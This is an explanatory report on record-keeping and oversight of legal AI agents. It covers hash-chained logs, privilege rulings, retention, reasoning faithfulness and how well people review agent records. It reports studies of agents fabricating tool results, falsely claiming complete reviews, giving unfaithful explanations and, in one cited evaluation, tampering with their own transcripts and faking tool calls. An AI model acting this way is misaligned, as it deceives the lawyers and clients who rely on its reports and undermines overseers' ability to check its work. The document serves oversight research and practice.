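With this design, a court could verify the lawyer's approval without seeing any other client's material. The system combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains for the timestamping service to stamp. To prove that one entry belongs to a batch of 1,000, the firm needs to disclose only about ten other hashes.

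The draft also includes a test for missing entries. For each of three kinds of work (legal queries, document generation and fact checks), the log must satisfy:

attempts = responses + refusals + errors

If the software logs a request but no outcome, the two sides of the equation don't match. If it logs neither, they still match, so Yamakawa overstates the check by calling it a "mathematical guarantee" that prevents selective logging. Yamakawa acknowledges in the draft that an operator could also invent an error entry to hide a real response, and suggests comparing the log with other records, such as those of web requests. The three kinds of work also fit agents poorly. A firm might log the whole memo as one document request and one response, which would satisfy the equation but leave out step 2.

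Signatures can become less reliable over time. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). P-256 is the draft's alternative signature method. Google didn't explain why it singled out P-256, but a day earlier US agencies had warned of discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography in use, as Martin (2026) reports in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*. A firm that keeps records for ten years should expect to sign them again with newer methods, ideally while the old signatures are still reliable. The draft recommends preparing for this.

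### Forty seconds of review

A log detailed enough to help in a careful lawyer's defense can also reveal a careless review. Suppose it shows that the lawyer in the example opened the memo forty seconds before approving it. Without that entry, the lawyer could testify to having reviewed the memo properly. The client's new lawyer would use the entry to ask how anyone could read the memo and check seven authorities in that time.

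The entry could also be unfair to the lawyer, who may have read a printed copy or compared the dates with the client's file before opening the memo in the system. A firm that logs viewing times should let reviewers record work they did outside the system.

Yamakawa's draft proposes detecting careless approval by measuring the time between the AI's output and the lawyer's decision. At the higher levels, it recommends flagging any approval that takes less than 10 seconds. The lawyer in the example would not be flagged, because the agent finished at 14:31 and the approval came at 16:40. The measured time is over two hours, even if the lawyer spent only forty seconds of it on the review.

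The draft also calculates the share of AI outputs that a lawyer has approved, changed or rejected. It calls 100% "ideal" and describes it as full professional oversight. The wrong memo would count towards that figure. The draft says that no technical mechanism can guarantee the depth of a lawyer's review, and that someone who knows about the 10-second limit can wait before clicking.

A short note of what the lawyer checked would be stronger evidence of supervision than an approval entry. If the firm had required the lawyer to include the delivery date from the email in such a note, the lawyer would probably have noticed the mistake.

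### Can an opponent demand the record?

The consultancy's lawyers would want to read the record of the limitation memo because it contains the client's documents, the lawyer's questions and an analysis of the claim's weak points. The Utah State Bar (2026) notes in a memo that each use of AI generates prompts, outputs and logs that may be discoverable, meaning the other side can demand them before trial.

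Two protections could apply in the United States. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material prepared in anticipation of litigation, although a court can sometimes order its disclosure. Several federal courts applied these protections to AI in 2026, and they didn't all agree.

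The best-known ruling went against the person who used AI. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence without being told to by his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that neither protection applied.

The exchanges weren't privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' inputs and disclose them to third parties. They weren't work product either, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff added that Heppner had waived privilege over anything from his lawyers that he had shared with Claude.

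Using AI does not necessarily destroy privilege, and Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) criticises commentary that says it always does. Rakoff left room for a different result if a lawyer had directed the work, since Claude might then arguably have functioned like a lawyer's agent.

Two other courts protected AI material that people without lawyers had created for their own civil cases. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", and that if uploading information to one waived work product protection, very little modern drafting would keep it, as the law firm Paul, Weiss reports. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, a Colorado case, the defendant asked which AI tool the plaintiff was using. Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) treated the plaintiff's use of AI as work product but didn't extend the protection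 to the tool's identity, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026).

The judges disagree mainly about whose thinking the doctrine protects. Rakoff reads it as protecting lawyers' mental processes, while the other two judges extended it to people who represent themselves. The disagreement matters less for a law firm's agent, because a lawyer gives the instructions. Arnold & Porter (2026) conclude from the rulings that protection is more likely for prompts written by lawyers and for business tools with strong confidentiality terms than for consumer products. The consultancy would therefore probably struggle to get the record of the limitation memo, which a lawyer commissioned for a planned lawsuit. But none of these three cases tested whether the doctrine protects the record of a law firm's own agent.

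If a client sued the firm for malpractice, the firm couldn't use privilege to keep the step 2 entry out of the case, because privilege belongs to the client.

Expert witnesses have less protection. In a pollution case in Connecticut, a team working for the expert Naomi Oreskes used GPT-4o to select documents for her to review. A judge ruled in November 2026 that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions and that the other side was entitled to them (Twigger, 2026, *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures*). The team had no complete record of its prompts. The organisation that hired Oreskes has until 18 December to comply.

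### What to keep and what to delete

The Connecticut case is a good reason to keep prompts, but orders that protect confidential documents can require deletion. According to an article on Mondaq, the order in *Morgan* bars anyone from putting confidential information into an AI platform unless the provider's contract forbids training on it or disclosing it to third parties. The provider must also let users delete the information on request.

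Such orders can apply even when nobody knowingly uploads a file. On 2 December 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas ruled against a defendant who had given an AI agent access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. The defendant argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive, but the judge held that giving the agent access counted as submitting them (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). A firm's event log could show which protected documents its agent opened, which would help a firm that had followed the order and hurt one that hadn't.

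Some firms may prefer zero data retention, meaning the AI provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after processing them. This leaves less for an opponent to demand from the provider or for a thief to steal. Under the Justice Department's guidance, prosecutors should examine whether choosing zero retention was reasonable and whether the company kept other evidence. A firm can combine zero retention at the provider with a log on its own systems.

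Yamakawa's draft allows deletion even though the log is append-only. The firm encrypts the text and stores it outside the hash chain, which contains only hashes. When the firm destroys the encryption key, nobody can read the text any more, but the chain still passes its checks. The log also records when and why the firm deleted the text. Whether this would satisfy a court order to delete depends on the order's wording.

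A firm must stop deleting records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, because destroying evidence then could bring separate sanctions. The draft calls for a legal hold, which blocks deletion during litigation, investigations and disciplinary proceedings. A hold can't recover text whose key is already gone. In the example, the complaint arrives nine months after the memo, so a firm that deletes everything after six months would have no records left to examine. It would be safer to keep the full record of a limitation memo for as long as the rest of the client's file, and to set shorter periods for routine work such as brainstorming.

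## Does the record show how the AI reached its answer?

A firm can keep the full record of the limitation memo, prove that nobody has altered it, and still not know why the agent used 20 November 2020. The event log may omit something that mattered. At step 2, the agent gave the reason that the final invoice marked the end of the consultancy's work, but the model may have settled on the date in some other way and composed that reason afterwards.

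A vendor can improve an incomplete log by recording more. Unfaithful explanations need a different remedy, because an explanation can be recorded in full and still be false about how the AI reached its answer.

### What the event log leaves out

An event log records what the agent did, so it omits any case the agent never found. Suppose a court has decided a dispute much like the client's, but its judgment uses the word "valuation" and the agent searched for "survey". The search at step 5 misses the case, and a reviewer could read every entry without learning it exists. The search terms are the best clue. If the log kept them, a lawyer who knows the field might notice they were too narrow.

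The log may also record too little about the sources the agent did find. De Martim (2026) argues in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* that legal AI connected to a database tends to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete, whereas earlier systems made documents up. The newer systems usually pick passages similar in meaning to the query, but that similarity doesn't show whether a rule was in force on a particular date. Amending statutes often give only the new wording, so a system has to follow a series of amendments to work out what the law was in, say, March 2020.

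A retrieved passage can also lack the text that gives it legal effect. De Martim gives the example of an item in Article 150 of Brazil's constitution that names religious bodies and their charities. The item has no legal consequence by itself, because the rule about them comes from the article's opening clause and intermediate items. In the memo's log, the entry "limitation statute, opened" would look the same whether the agent received the current text, a superseded text or a section without its exceptions. De Martim doesn't measure how often this happens. A reviewer could check for it if the log kept the retrieved text and its version, which some structured databases could record.

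The record can also have gaps because some agents hand parts of a task to subagents, other AI agents working under them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had to collect the subagents' records separately to tell what the agents had read. A firm that exported only the main agent's log might have no record of a subagent reading the invoices.

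### Invented results and unfinished work

An agent sometimes reports a result that its tools never returned. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made some of the tools fail. Of 2,100 runs with failing tools, 17.3% ended with the agent stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B.

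The kind of tool failure mattered more than the model. When a tool denied permission, the agents usually reported that they couldn't get the data. When a tool returned only part of the data without warning, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. In one run, an agent added up half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the right answer was $48,750.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It counted a response as dishonest if the model asserted a value that the tool's output couldn't support, or blamed a restriction that didn't exist. With a typical business prompt, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% when it reported success and returned a redacted value. The overall rate fell to 0.87% when the model was required to state, before answering,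 whether retrieval had worked.

Most of the models in these two experiments are older or smaller than today's best, so the rates probably don't apply to current legal products, but the pattern may well hold. If a case-law database times out, an agent will probably report the problem. If the database returns only the first 50 of 90 cases with a success message, the agent may treat them as the full set, and the log will show a successful search. A reviewer needs the returned text, or at least the number of results, to see that cases are missing.

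An agent can also report a tool's result before the tool runs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 13 models and found fabricated tool use in up to 42.5% of a model's wrong answers. In many runs, the model wrote its tool request and final answer together, and the software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool had started. This was partly a software fault, and an event log would reveal the problem because it would have no entry for the tool's output.

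The tests closest to legal work are perhaps those that check an AI's claim to have finished a review. Smyth and colleagues asked agents running on 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files such as software code and mathematical proofs. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have finished, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap.

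Agents that falsely claimed to have done a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these percentages aren't typical of all agent work. But a lawyer who asks an agent to review every contract in a data room is setting a similar task.

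The researchers caught the false claims by comparing the agents' reports with the logged tool calls. A law firm could similarly compare the contracts in the data room with the files the agent opened. Even a complete match would prove only that the agent opened each file. In 17.8% of the runs that covered every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

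An explanation can seem reasonable without being faithful to how the AI reached its answer. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that in law, an unfaithful explanation can make a biased or arbitrary pattern look like principled reasoning.

Much of the research concerns a model's chain of thought, the text it generates while working towards an answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which this text can be unfaithful:

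- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it.
- Writing the text helps the model compute the answer, but the words don't describe the computation.
- The choice of words carries information that an ordinary reader can't see.

A model's reasons for departing from a source can look responsible. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified models' reasoning about sources they were supposed to follow. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning on "opposing sources", the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. If an agent did this when asked for an accurate summary of the other side's expert report, the lawyer would have a serious problem, however careful the agent's reasons sounded.

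### What the hint experiments found

Researchers can't directly observe why a model chose an answer, so they often plant a reason and check whether the model mentions it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful explanations, which left out the hint, were longer than faithful ones, so greater length did not indicate that an explanation was faithful.

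Young repeated the experiment with 498 questions and 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The hint they acknowledged least often, at 35.5%, was a claim that they had given the same answer before.

These higher figures don't show that newer models are more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, different grading and possible updates to the model. Grading the same responses with a second method gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. With this much variation, a law firm can't use any single percentage to determine how often its agent's reasons are faithful.

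A legal agent is more likely to find a hint in a document than in the lawyer's instruction. For example, the client's file might contain an email from a partner who hopes the claim is still in time. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested this kind of influence on 15 open-weight models. They put a person's preferences on political, ethical and similar questions either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as emails and notes. They checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences.

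All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a user message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw documents than when a summary stated it. Telling the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed a related gap for seven models and widened it for four, so an instruction to "explain what influenced you" is not a dependable fix.

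Asking another AI model to review the memo can introduce the same problem. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), AI evaluators preferred answers labelled as the work of an expert or a human to those labelled as AI output, and their explanations didn't mention the label.

Planting hints makes the hint experiments artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without hints, though it was generally less common in models trained to reason at length.

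### Newer models and summarised reasoning

Developers' reports suggest that some newer models are harder to check by reading their written reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought. The model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Adding six years to a date is probably one of them, so an explanation of that step might have little to do with how the model did it.

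Google DeepMind also described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, although the model's reasoning remained legible. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less of it in its more powerful models. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

Lawyers may not see the original reasoning, because some providers show only a summary. Developers may withhold the full text because competitors could use it to train their own models, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman recommend giving access to qualified outsiders such as accredited researchers, but that wouldn't help an ordinary law firm.

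A shorter account may leave out what a reviewer needs. Using a rough keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young didn't test providers' summaries, but a lawyer who has only a summary can't tell whether it left out a similar acknowledgement.

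### A test on legal tasks

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether a model's legal conclusion depends on the authority it names. They gave seven open-weight models the facts of a case and asked, for example, whether the facts showed a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. They then kept the facts the same and asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. The models had to name the authority they relied on.

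The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their responses. Their verdicts changed much less consistently when the authority changed:

- In cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, 30.0% to 76.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the model and the pair of authorities or issues.
- For clauses in nondisclosure agreements, the range was 43.3% to 50.0%.
- In a US case-law task, replacing the name of the precedent with "Doe v. Roe" changed the chosen holding in at most 21.7% of cases.

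An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts may violate both articles or neither. The researchers therefore looked separately at cases where the right answers differed. In these cases the verdict should always have changed, but for the nondisclosure agreements it changed only 50.0% to 66.7% of the time.

Even this test doesn't isolate unfaithfulness, because a model that misreads a contract would also fail it. In the US case-law task, models may have been able to identify the holding from the surrounding text without the case name. The samples were also small, usually 30 cases per model, and the study didn't include the strongest commercial models. The study is still useful evidence against treating a correct citation as proof that the conclusion came from it. The limitation memo, for example, reaches the wrong answer even though every authority in it is right.

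### Can a reader test the argument instead?

Despite these findings, lawyers can assess an agent's argument without knowing what produced it, just as they can assess a judgment without knowing what really persuaded the judge. They can ask whether the authorities support the legal rule, whether the evidence supports the facts and whether the conclusion follows.

This works well on the reason given at step 2. A reader who knows that time runs from delivery of the defective report can see that the model was wrong to count from the end of the consultancy's work. The reader can spot this error from the stated reason even if the model wrote it after choosing the date. Without that reason, the reader would see only a plausible date.

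The reply is much weaker when something is missing. If the agent never opened a contrary case, its argument from the six cases it did open may still be sound, and testing each step won't reveal the contrary case. The same is true of a document that the agent wrongly excluded from a set of evidence, because the agent's stated reasoning may never mention it.

The event log can help reviewers find some omissions in the stated reasoning. At step 2, the log lists the delivery email among the documents opened, but the stated reasoning mentions only the invoice. A reviewer who compares the two has good reason to open the email. The comparison can't reveal a document missing from both, and a tidy argument may make readers less inclined to look for one.

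Faithfulness also matters when a firm searches its logs for similar errors. If the agent in the example had actually picked the latest date in the file, a search for dates taken from invoices would miss wrong dates taken from letters and emails.

A model's stated reasons help somewhat in predicting what it will do in other cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked AI models to predict how another model would answer a slightly changed question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. Across 18 models, the explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in accuracy. But 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car and cited a principle against taking active measures, then chose to swerve when the pedestrians' genders were swapped. The questions covered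 health, business and ethics, so the figures for legal work could differ.

Researchers also have methods for reading a model's internal activity directly. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that tools that translate this activity into text already support some of the company's monitoring, but that the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

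### What deserves trust in a legal record

The table ranks four kinds of entry in the memo's record from most to least trustworthy.

| Entry | What a reviewer can take from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logged event: delivery email opened | The agent had access to the email | Whether the agent used the date in it |
| Stored tool output: results of the case search | What the database returned | What the search missed, and whether the results are current |
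| The agent's report of its work: "Seven of seven citations confirmed" | A claim to compare with the log | Whether each authority supports the memo |
| Stated reason: "The final invoice marks the end of the consultancy's work" | An argument to test | Why the agent chose the date |

Logged events deserve the most trust only if they are written by software the agent can't control. When OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, some experimented with tampering with their own transcripts. Smyth and colleagues cite the independent evaluator METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A law firm should therefore ask its vendor whether the agent can write to the log.

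If the agent's account conflicts with a properly protected log, the reviewer should trust the log. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent said it could see a page of reservation details, although it had never captured the page. It then created two real calendar events from those details. A legal agent could similarly claim to have confirmed a filing deadline and enter the date in the firm's calendar without opening the source, so the lawyer should check that the log records that step.

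## Do people find the errors when they read a long record?

The limitation memo's record contains two clues that the date is wrong: the delivery email in the event log and the weak reason given for using the invoice. A reviewer has to notice them among many other entries, most of which describe steps that went well.

The closest experiments come from Microsoft Research. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people checked an agent's web research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses websites and works with files. Its interface shows a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and screenshots, much like the displays in current legal products.

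### Checking with an ordinary list of steps

The researchers first watched people use the standard interface. Participants ran three tasks at once, to imitate how people would use an agent at work. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again.

- The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart. One of nine completed attempts ended with the wrong result.
- It had to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. Five of ten attempts ended with the wrong result.
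- It had to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts ended with the wrong result.

The aquarium task most resembles the limitation memo, because the agent had to find facts and then do arithmetic with them. The most common error, which six participants encountered, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of them noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

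In the one failed pizza attempt, the log was wrong. It listed three items as added to the cart by the agent when the cart held only two, and the participant read the log and believed it.

These figures don't measure how often people spotted errors, because a participant could notice a problem and fail to fix it, or choose to leave it. One saw that the agent was using an unofficial website for the aquarium prices but trusted it anyway. Another noticed that a recipe was missing but thought the list was "probably good enough".

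Several participants looked mainly at the final answer, and several checked further only when something in it seemed unlikely. That is a sensible way to save time, but it would help little with the limitation memo, because a deadline in November 2026 looks as plausible as one in March.

### Flowcharts, citations and lists of requirements

Participants complained that the standard record was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three ways of summarising it. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text explained the answer and linked its claims to the relevant screenshots. A third summary listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

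Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, tried all three designs. They imagined coming back to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. They could also say there wasn't enough information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. The full list of steps was always available.

| Design | Judged wrong answers correctly | Judged correct answers correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
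|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Text with linked citations | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

People did worst with the design that focused most on the agent's process. But each design had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference. There were only two wrong answers per design, so each percentage in the first column is based on about two dozen judgments. The gap between the flowchart and the list of requirements is about six judgments.

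The list also took the longest. Participants went back to the full record eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. They may have caught more errors with the list partly because they spent longer looking.

On average, participants liked the full record least of the four displays. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the full record came first because of its detail. A lawyer could easily feel safer with a complete log for the same reason, even though people using much the same display had missed important errors in the earlier study.

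### A better interface left people more confident

For the last study, the researchers combined the most promising features in one interface. It kept the full record and added requirements, assumptions and highlighted evidence, with links between them. A mark on each requirement showed whether the agent had met it, contradicted it or found too little information.

Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely.

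Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new interface, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%. Average confidence in the wrong answers that participants accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary record and the new interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary record and none with the new interface. For a law firm, accepting a wrong memo is usually more serious than rejecting a correct one, and the new interface did not reduce how often participants accepted wrong answers.

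With the new interface, participants' confidence scores were higher for wrong answers they had accepted (4.8) than for wrong answers they had caught (4.2). A partner who asks an associate how sure they are might therefore be reassured about an answer that is wrong.

All of these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a decrease of 0.52 standard deviations to an increase of 0.94, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate decline to a large improvement. The interval for the time needed to reject a wrong answer includes a slight increase. The interval for misplaced confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero.

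### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to explain their judgments. In the comparison of the three designs, the most common explanation for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent had approached the task reasonably. One participant wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Others were reassured because the display showed evidence for each point, even though the answer was still wrong.

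The record of the limitation memo would be persuasive for the same reasons. A careful lawyer would take much the same twelve steps in much the same order. A flowchart of the memo would show "extract facts and dates" in the right place. The invoice supporting the date is real and does show 20 November 2020.

People also tended to check the parts that were easiest to verify. In the last study, nearly all participants checked parts such as the arithmetic, and some then missed an error elsewhere. In the memo, the arithmetic and citations are easy to verify, and both are correct.

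Participants also caught errors by reading about the process, particularly when a step was missing. One correctly rejected a list of family hikes because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers recommending them had children. A lawyer could similarly notice that an agent had skipped step 8 and never checked whether later courts had overruled its cases. Reading about the process helps much less when the agent takes the right step but does it badly.

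A list of assumptions might help reviewers here if it included "the claim arose on the date of the last invoice". A list of requirements might not help, because the researchers wrote the lists by hand from the agent's own account, and the display showed a requirement as met even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. "Identify the date on which the claim arose" would have a tick beside it even if the date was wrong.

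Participants also knew they couldn't see what the agent had failed to look for. In the last study, every participant said on at least one task that the agent hadn't been thorough enough. One explained, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong". A lawyer has the same difficulty with a case the agent never found.

### Would lawyers do better?

Lawyers may do better than these participants because they know their subject. One who handles limitation questions every week might stop at the word "invoice" in step 2. Lawyers also have professional duties and clients who may sue them, whereas a participant who misjudges an aquarium price loses nothing.

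Other differences point the opposite way. The participants knew that some answers might be wrong and that their task was to judge them. Many did the task themselves in the browser, which the researchers think may have hidden differences between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life. The questions were fairly short and mostly had a single right answer that anyone could look up, while a legal memo may depend on a judgment that can't be checked that way.

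The studies are good evidence that a detailed record doesn't guarantee a good check, but fairly weak evidence of how often a lawyer would miss an error.

### What developers do with agent records at work

Software developers have more experience supervising agents than almost any other profession. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 12 of whom used agents every day.

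The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never deliberately read its reasoning. Those who did read it usually skimmed. One developer looked at the plan and the result and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between."

They put more effort into reviewing the finished code, but they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
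- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, reasons and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well.

Lawyers could easily fall into similar habits. Several legal products prompt the user to approve a plan, but the plan for the limitation memo would only list extracting the dates as a step. It couldn't show which date the agent would choose. The memo's closest equivalent to a software test is the citation check at step 12, which the memo passes.

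Trusting an agent's work in an unfamiliar area is perhaps the most dangerous habit. One developer, who had released a feature in a programming language that was new to them, said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A lawyer who asks an agent about another state's limitation rules may likewise find nothing wrong with step 2.

Some developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would rely on. Developers checked more when the stakes were higher, as the ABA's ethics committee also expects lawyers to do.

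The interviews only cover what these developers said they did, so they can't show how many errors the developers missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest is one reason they could manage without reading the reasoning. Skipping the reasoning would be riskier on a longer task, but there would also be more of it to read.

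### How long experts need to find the faulty step

Computer scientists have built several collections of agent records in which experts mark the mistakes, mainly to test whether AI models find the same ones. The time the experts spend marking them also gives an idea of how long a careful reading takes.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a collection built from 184 failed runs. Annotators had to find the decisive error in each run, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the limitation memo, the decisive error is the choice of date at step 2.

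Three experts in AI agents spent a total of about 84 hours on the 184 records, or just under half an hour per record. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. Labeling was difficult partly because a run could contain several mistakes, and they had to decide which one caused the failure. They sometimes had to visit the websites the agent had used to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

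*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 148 records of AI agents' work, with 841 marked errors. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and in finding faults in logs marked the errors. They took about 30 minutes to annotate a record of an agent answering research questions and about 40 minutes for one of an agent fixing software. Four further rounds of verification brought the total to nearly two hours per record, which didn't include checking sources outside the record.

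In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two people independently look for the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for where the mistake was. Those scores are good, but the two trained readers still disagreed on a fair number of runs.

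| Collection | Records | Time per record | Evidence on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (Zhang and colleagues) | 184 | Just under half an hour of expert time | Annotators uncertain about 15% to 30% of labels |
| TRAIL (Deshpande and colleagues) | 148 | 30 to 40 minutes, or nearly two hours with verification | Verifiers changed 5% to 6% of the logged operations they reviewed |
| TRAVERSE (Rahman and colleagues) | 2,518 annotated runs, 1,423 of them in the published test | Not reported | Kappa of 0.73 on the first mistake |

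People working separately would probably agree less often than the low rate of changes in TRAIL suggests, because a verifier who sees an existing label may be inclined to leave it.

A lawyer may need more than half an hour to check one memo. The Who&When annotators were specialists who knew that every run had failed, whereas a lawyer reviewing the limitation memo doesn't know whether it contains an error, so can't tell when to stop looking. The lawyer also has to open outside sources, which the TRAIL annotators didn't do. The research records in TRAIL were also short, with about eight logged operations on average.

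Even careful labels can be disputed. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. In 37 of those 88, they placed the origin of the failure earlier than the step the human experts had marked. Some of this difference is a matter of definition, because an early error may do no harm until a later step relies on it. They used an AI model, Claude, to annotate the runs, so their placements aren't necessarily better than the experts'.

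A simple text search showed that in 26 of the 58 longer Who&When runs, a content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these runs, the label attributes the failure to a different agent. That may still be correct if an earlier mistake had already made the run certain to fail, but the labels don't show that the final answer came from a crash.

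Wang and colleagues also found that errors tended to enter early, typically about 18% of the way through a run, which would be around step 2 of a twelve-step memo. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. The delivery email is evidence of this kind. This is encouraging for reviewers, but they still have to recognise the evidence when they read it. Long records make that harder, and the researchers left out seven of more than 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass".

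### Can an AI model find the step instead?

If people struggle to read long records, a firm could have another AI model read them and flag the doubtful steps, but this worked badly in 2025. The best method Zhang and colleagues tested found the decisive step in 14.2% of the Who&When runs. On TRAIL, the best model identified both the location and the type of error with 11% accuracy.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a best score of 45.2% on the 126 shorter Who&When runs, where random guessing scores 11.9%. *DeFA* (October 2026) reached 52.7% on Who&When with the model GLM-5.2. Its method links each step to the earlier steps it drew on and the later steps it affected. The method also reached 80.3% on the text part of Who&When Pro, a larger successor.

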